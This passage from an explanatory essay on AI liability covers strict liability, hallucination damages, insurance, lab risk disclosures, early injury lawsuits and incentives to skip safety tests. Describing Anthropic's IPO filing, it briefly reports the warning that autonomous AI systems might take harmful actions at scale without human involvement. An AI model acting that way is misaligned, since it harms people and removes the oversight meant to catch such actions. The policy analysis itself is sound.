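where u is the value of the algorithm to one user, N is the number of households, and h is the expected harm that one more user causes to each household and to the developer. An unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the algorithm whenever u is at least h. If the government charges it for the harm that actually occurs to all N households, which is what full strict liability would do, the developer makes the right decisions about both testing and release.

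Full liability works in this model because the developer captures every benefit. The developer is a monopolist that charges users exactly what the algorithm is worth to them, and the algorithm has no external benefits. If the lab in the worked example could also capture every benefit, it would take in $300 million. Under full strict liability, it would then net $160 million from a careful release and $100 million from a careless one, so it would release with care. Because the model has no uncaptured benefits, it cannot show whether they justify an offset.

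The result changes when developers are more optimistic than the public. A developer that underestimates the harm also underestimates the damages it will pay, so its optimism acts like a discount on its liability. Suppose the subsidized lab in the example believes its model is only 40% as dangerous as it is. It expects the $60 million of safety work to save it $48 million in damages, so it skips the work even though it is fully liable.

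The government could instead tax developers in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. But the right tax depends on what each developer believes, because an optimistic developer needs a higher tax to behave well. Developers would therefore pretend to be more worried than they are. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a regulator can avoid this problem by controlling releases directly. The regulator first permits a full release or limits the developer to a test of a certain size, then uses the results to approve or withdraw the algorithm. This policy reaches the best outcome in the model even when the developer cannot pay for all the harm.

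That conclusion assumes that the public's beliefs are the right standard for judging a release. If the regulator, rather than the developer, is mistaken, its approval decisions will reflect the mistake. The model also leaves out the developer's choice of what to build. In the first version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how novel the algorithm would be, and more novel algorithms carried more uncertainty about harm. Regulatory approval was not enough in that version, because developers still had reason to design algorithms that were too risky. Full liability produced the best outcome as long as developers could pay. If they could not, combining liability with mandatory testing came close. Everyone in that version shared the same beliefs, so neither version covers an optimistic developer who also chooses what to build.

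*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) examines who should pay when an AI system makes a mistake. It models an expert, such as a doctor, who uses AI to choose between a safe option and a risky one that might injure a patient. The expert can pay to check the AI's answer but may miss an error. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, but the expert cannot see how much it has spent.

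If only the expert is liable, the expert makes good decisions about when to check and when to take the risk. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because it pays no damages and customers will not pay more for an improvement they cannot see. If the developer is liable instead, it spends something on accuracy, but less than is best for society, because it considers the damages it would save and ignores the other benefits to the expert.

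Checking by the expert also reduces the developer's incentive to improve the system's accuracy, so better human oversight can lead to a less accurate system. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the risky option turns out badly 30% of the time, causing a loss of 20. If the expert never checks, each percentage point of accuracy saves a liable developer 0.03 in expected damages. If the expert checks and catches 80% of the system's errors, each point saves only 0.006.

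The best liability rule depends on how accurate AI systems are. While they are only moderately accurate, it may be better to make experts liable, because this encourages them to check. Once the systems are so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, it is better to make developers liable. Shielding both from liability combines the disadvantages of the two rules.

These results bear on the RISE Act, which would shield developers when licensed professionals use their products. In the model, such a shield eliminates spending on accuracy unless customers can observe how accurate a system is. If they can, making the professional liable leads to the best outcome. The act's requirement to publish test results and known limitations could therefore matter more than it seems, if professionals can judge accuracy from the documents. The model probably exaggerates the danger of a shield, since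 real developers can lose customers when their products make mistakes.

A lab may also pass the cost of its liability on to other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a lab that sells access to its model to companies that build products with it. Making the lab liable increases safety spending directly, but it also lowers profits for the lab and those companies, which leaves less money for safety. Either effect can be larger, depending on the costs. In one case they cancel out because the lab raises its access fees by enough to cover its liability, and no company's safety spending or profit changes.

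### What insurance would add

Insurance could make up for some of what courts miss. If an insurer could check the lab's safety work, it might charge about $80 million to cover a careful release and $200 million for a careless one. The lab would then save $120 million in premiums by spending $60 million on safety, before anyone had been hurt. If the insurer could not tell the difference, it would have to charge the same for either release, and insurance would weaken the lab's reason to take care.

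*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that if insurers are very good at reducing certain kinds of harm, that is a reason to make developers more liable for those harms. A discount on damages would shrink the losses that developers need to insure, which would weaken insurers' incentive to prevent those losses.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies, and see them as a sign of how uncertain the risks are. An exclusion does not reduce what a company owes, so a business that uses AI may respond by choosing a safer model or demanding that the lab promise to compensate it, though these are predictions.

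Other insurers have begun selling policies designed for AI. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering businesses cover through Lloyd's of London against claims that arise because an AI tool performed worse than expected. This kind of policy covers ordinary failures, such as a customer service chatbot giving wrong answers, so its availability does not show that anyone will insure a frontier lab against a catastrophe.

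Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Weil's proposal to require insurance before release could therefore block some models altogether, unless investors set aside money for such losses or the law limited the cover required.

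### What labs have told investors

The warning comes from the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 before offering shares to the public. Companies have to tell potential investors about the main risks to their business, and Anthropic's list was unusually long. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that it took up 93 of 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that it ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when Meta first sold shares.

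Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." It also told investors that its models might improve faster than it could put adequate safety measures in place, which could lead to accidents, government intervention and damage to its reputation. Autonomous systems might take harmful actions on a large scale without human involvement. According to EconoTimes, the company also warned that extra safety testing could affect its competitive position, perhaps because a delay would help its rivals. The cost of care at a real lab may therefore include lost sales as well as engineers' time.

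Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. This is partly due to its legal purpose. A harm matters less to investors than to the public if no court will make Anthropic pay for it and it does not hurt the company's sales. A long list of warnings also helps protect a company if shareholders later sue it for hiding a risk. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic sees accidents as a threat to its business, but it does not show how much more the company spends on safety because of possible lawsuits.

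### Changes after the first injury suits

Labs have changed their products since families began to sue. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, about a month after the Raine suit. In October 2025, Character.AI, the chatbot service at the center of *Garcia*, announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor conversations for signs that a user is in distress.

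The timing suggests that lawsuits contributed to the changes, but the companies were also facing critical news coverage, government inquiries and new legislation. Nobody has separated these influences or measured how many injuries the changes prevented. Most of the changes protect users, so they provide little evidence about whether liability leads labs to spend more on protecting strangers, such as the owner of the emptied wallet.

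Several of the suits also allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into a week so that it could launch a day before a Google product. OpenAI has answered that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. If courts decide these claims, they will have to judge a lab's safety testing, the kind of precaution that courts in the worked example might not see.

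Publicity from a lawsuit can matter as much as the damages. Ramakrishnan quotes a book by the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick reporting that several studies found the risk to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it might lose. He also cites evidence that investigations by plaintiffs' lawyers have helped start car recalls. A negligence rule encourages such investigations because plaintiffs have to show what the company did wrong.

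Reputation could change some of the results in the table. If a careless release would cost the lab $70 million more in lost customers than a careful one, the lab would spend the $60 million on safety even with immunity. Reputation gives the weakest protection when customers do not notice the harm or do not care about it, which is more likely when the victims are strangers.

### Whether liability discourages labs from looking for risks

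Lawsuits can reveal hidden information, but Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of being sued may discourage a lab from producing that information. A lab that tests its model can cite the tests as proof of care, but the results may also help a plaintiff prove that the model caused an injury and that the lab knew about the danger, which could lead to punitive damages.

This could stop a lab from running a useful test. Suppose a test costs $1 million and would improve the model enough to earn the lab another $3 million, so the lab would run it if nobody could sue. There is a 20% chance that the test will reveal a warning sign that nobody knows how to fix. If the lab then released the model anyway, the record of that finding would raise its expected damages by $15 million. That risk costs the lab $3 million on average, which is more than the test's $2 million net gain, so the lab doesn't run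 the test.

Ramakrishnan points to lawsuits over toxic substances, where companies have faced similar incentives. He expects the problem to be worse for AI because regulators can require makers of cars, chemicals and many consumer goods to test their products or report hazards, while AI developers have no comparable regulator. Society also depends on frontier labs to discover many of the risks. He presents this as a prediction about incentives, and no study has measured how many AI safety tests labs have skipped or kept private because of liability.

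Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer have to prove that the lab was careless, so a record of what it knew would matter less. But evidence of bad conduct could still lead to punitive damages or a larger award for pain and suffering. The lab would also have a stronger reason to avoid evidence that its model caused harm, because that evidence alone could make it liable.

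This could affect how a lab releases a model. Victims have more trouble tracing an attack to a model that anyone can download, so a lab that wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to choose this riskier form of release. Under negligence, the lab also has to consider that a court may find this choice careless, a deterrent that strict liability lacks.

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would make ignorance more expensive for labs. A lab that harmed someone could owe extra damages if it had failed to look for or report the harm, or had not hired independent experts to investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and executives could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts. A lab could also face penalties for omitting a precaution that a comparable lab was already using.

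In the example, extra damages for not testing would change the lab's decision if their expected cost were $2 million, because testing would leave the lab only $1 million worse off on average. But a legislature would have to make the penalty large enough to outweigh the danger of creating a damaging record, and that danger is greatest for the most serious risks. A penalty also has little effect on a lab that the disaster would bankrupt anyway. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that changes to liability law can solve the problem, and concludes that the law should require labs to investigate their models' risks and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do.
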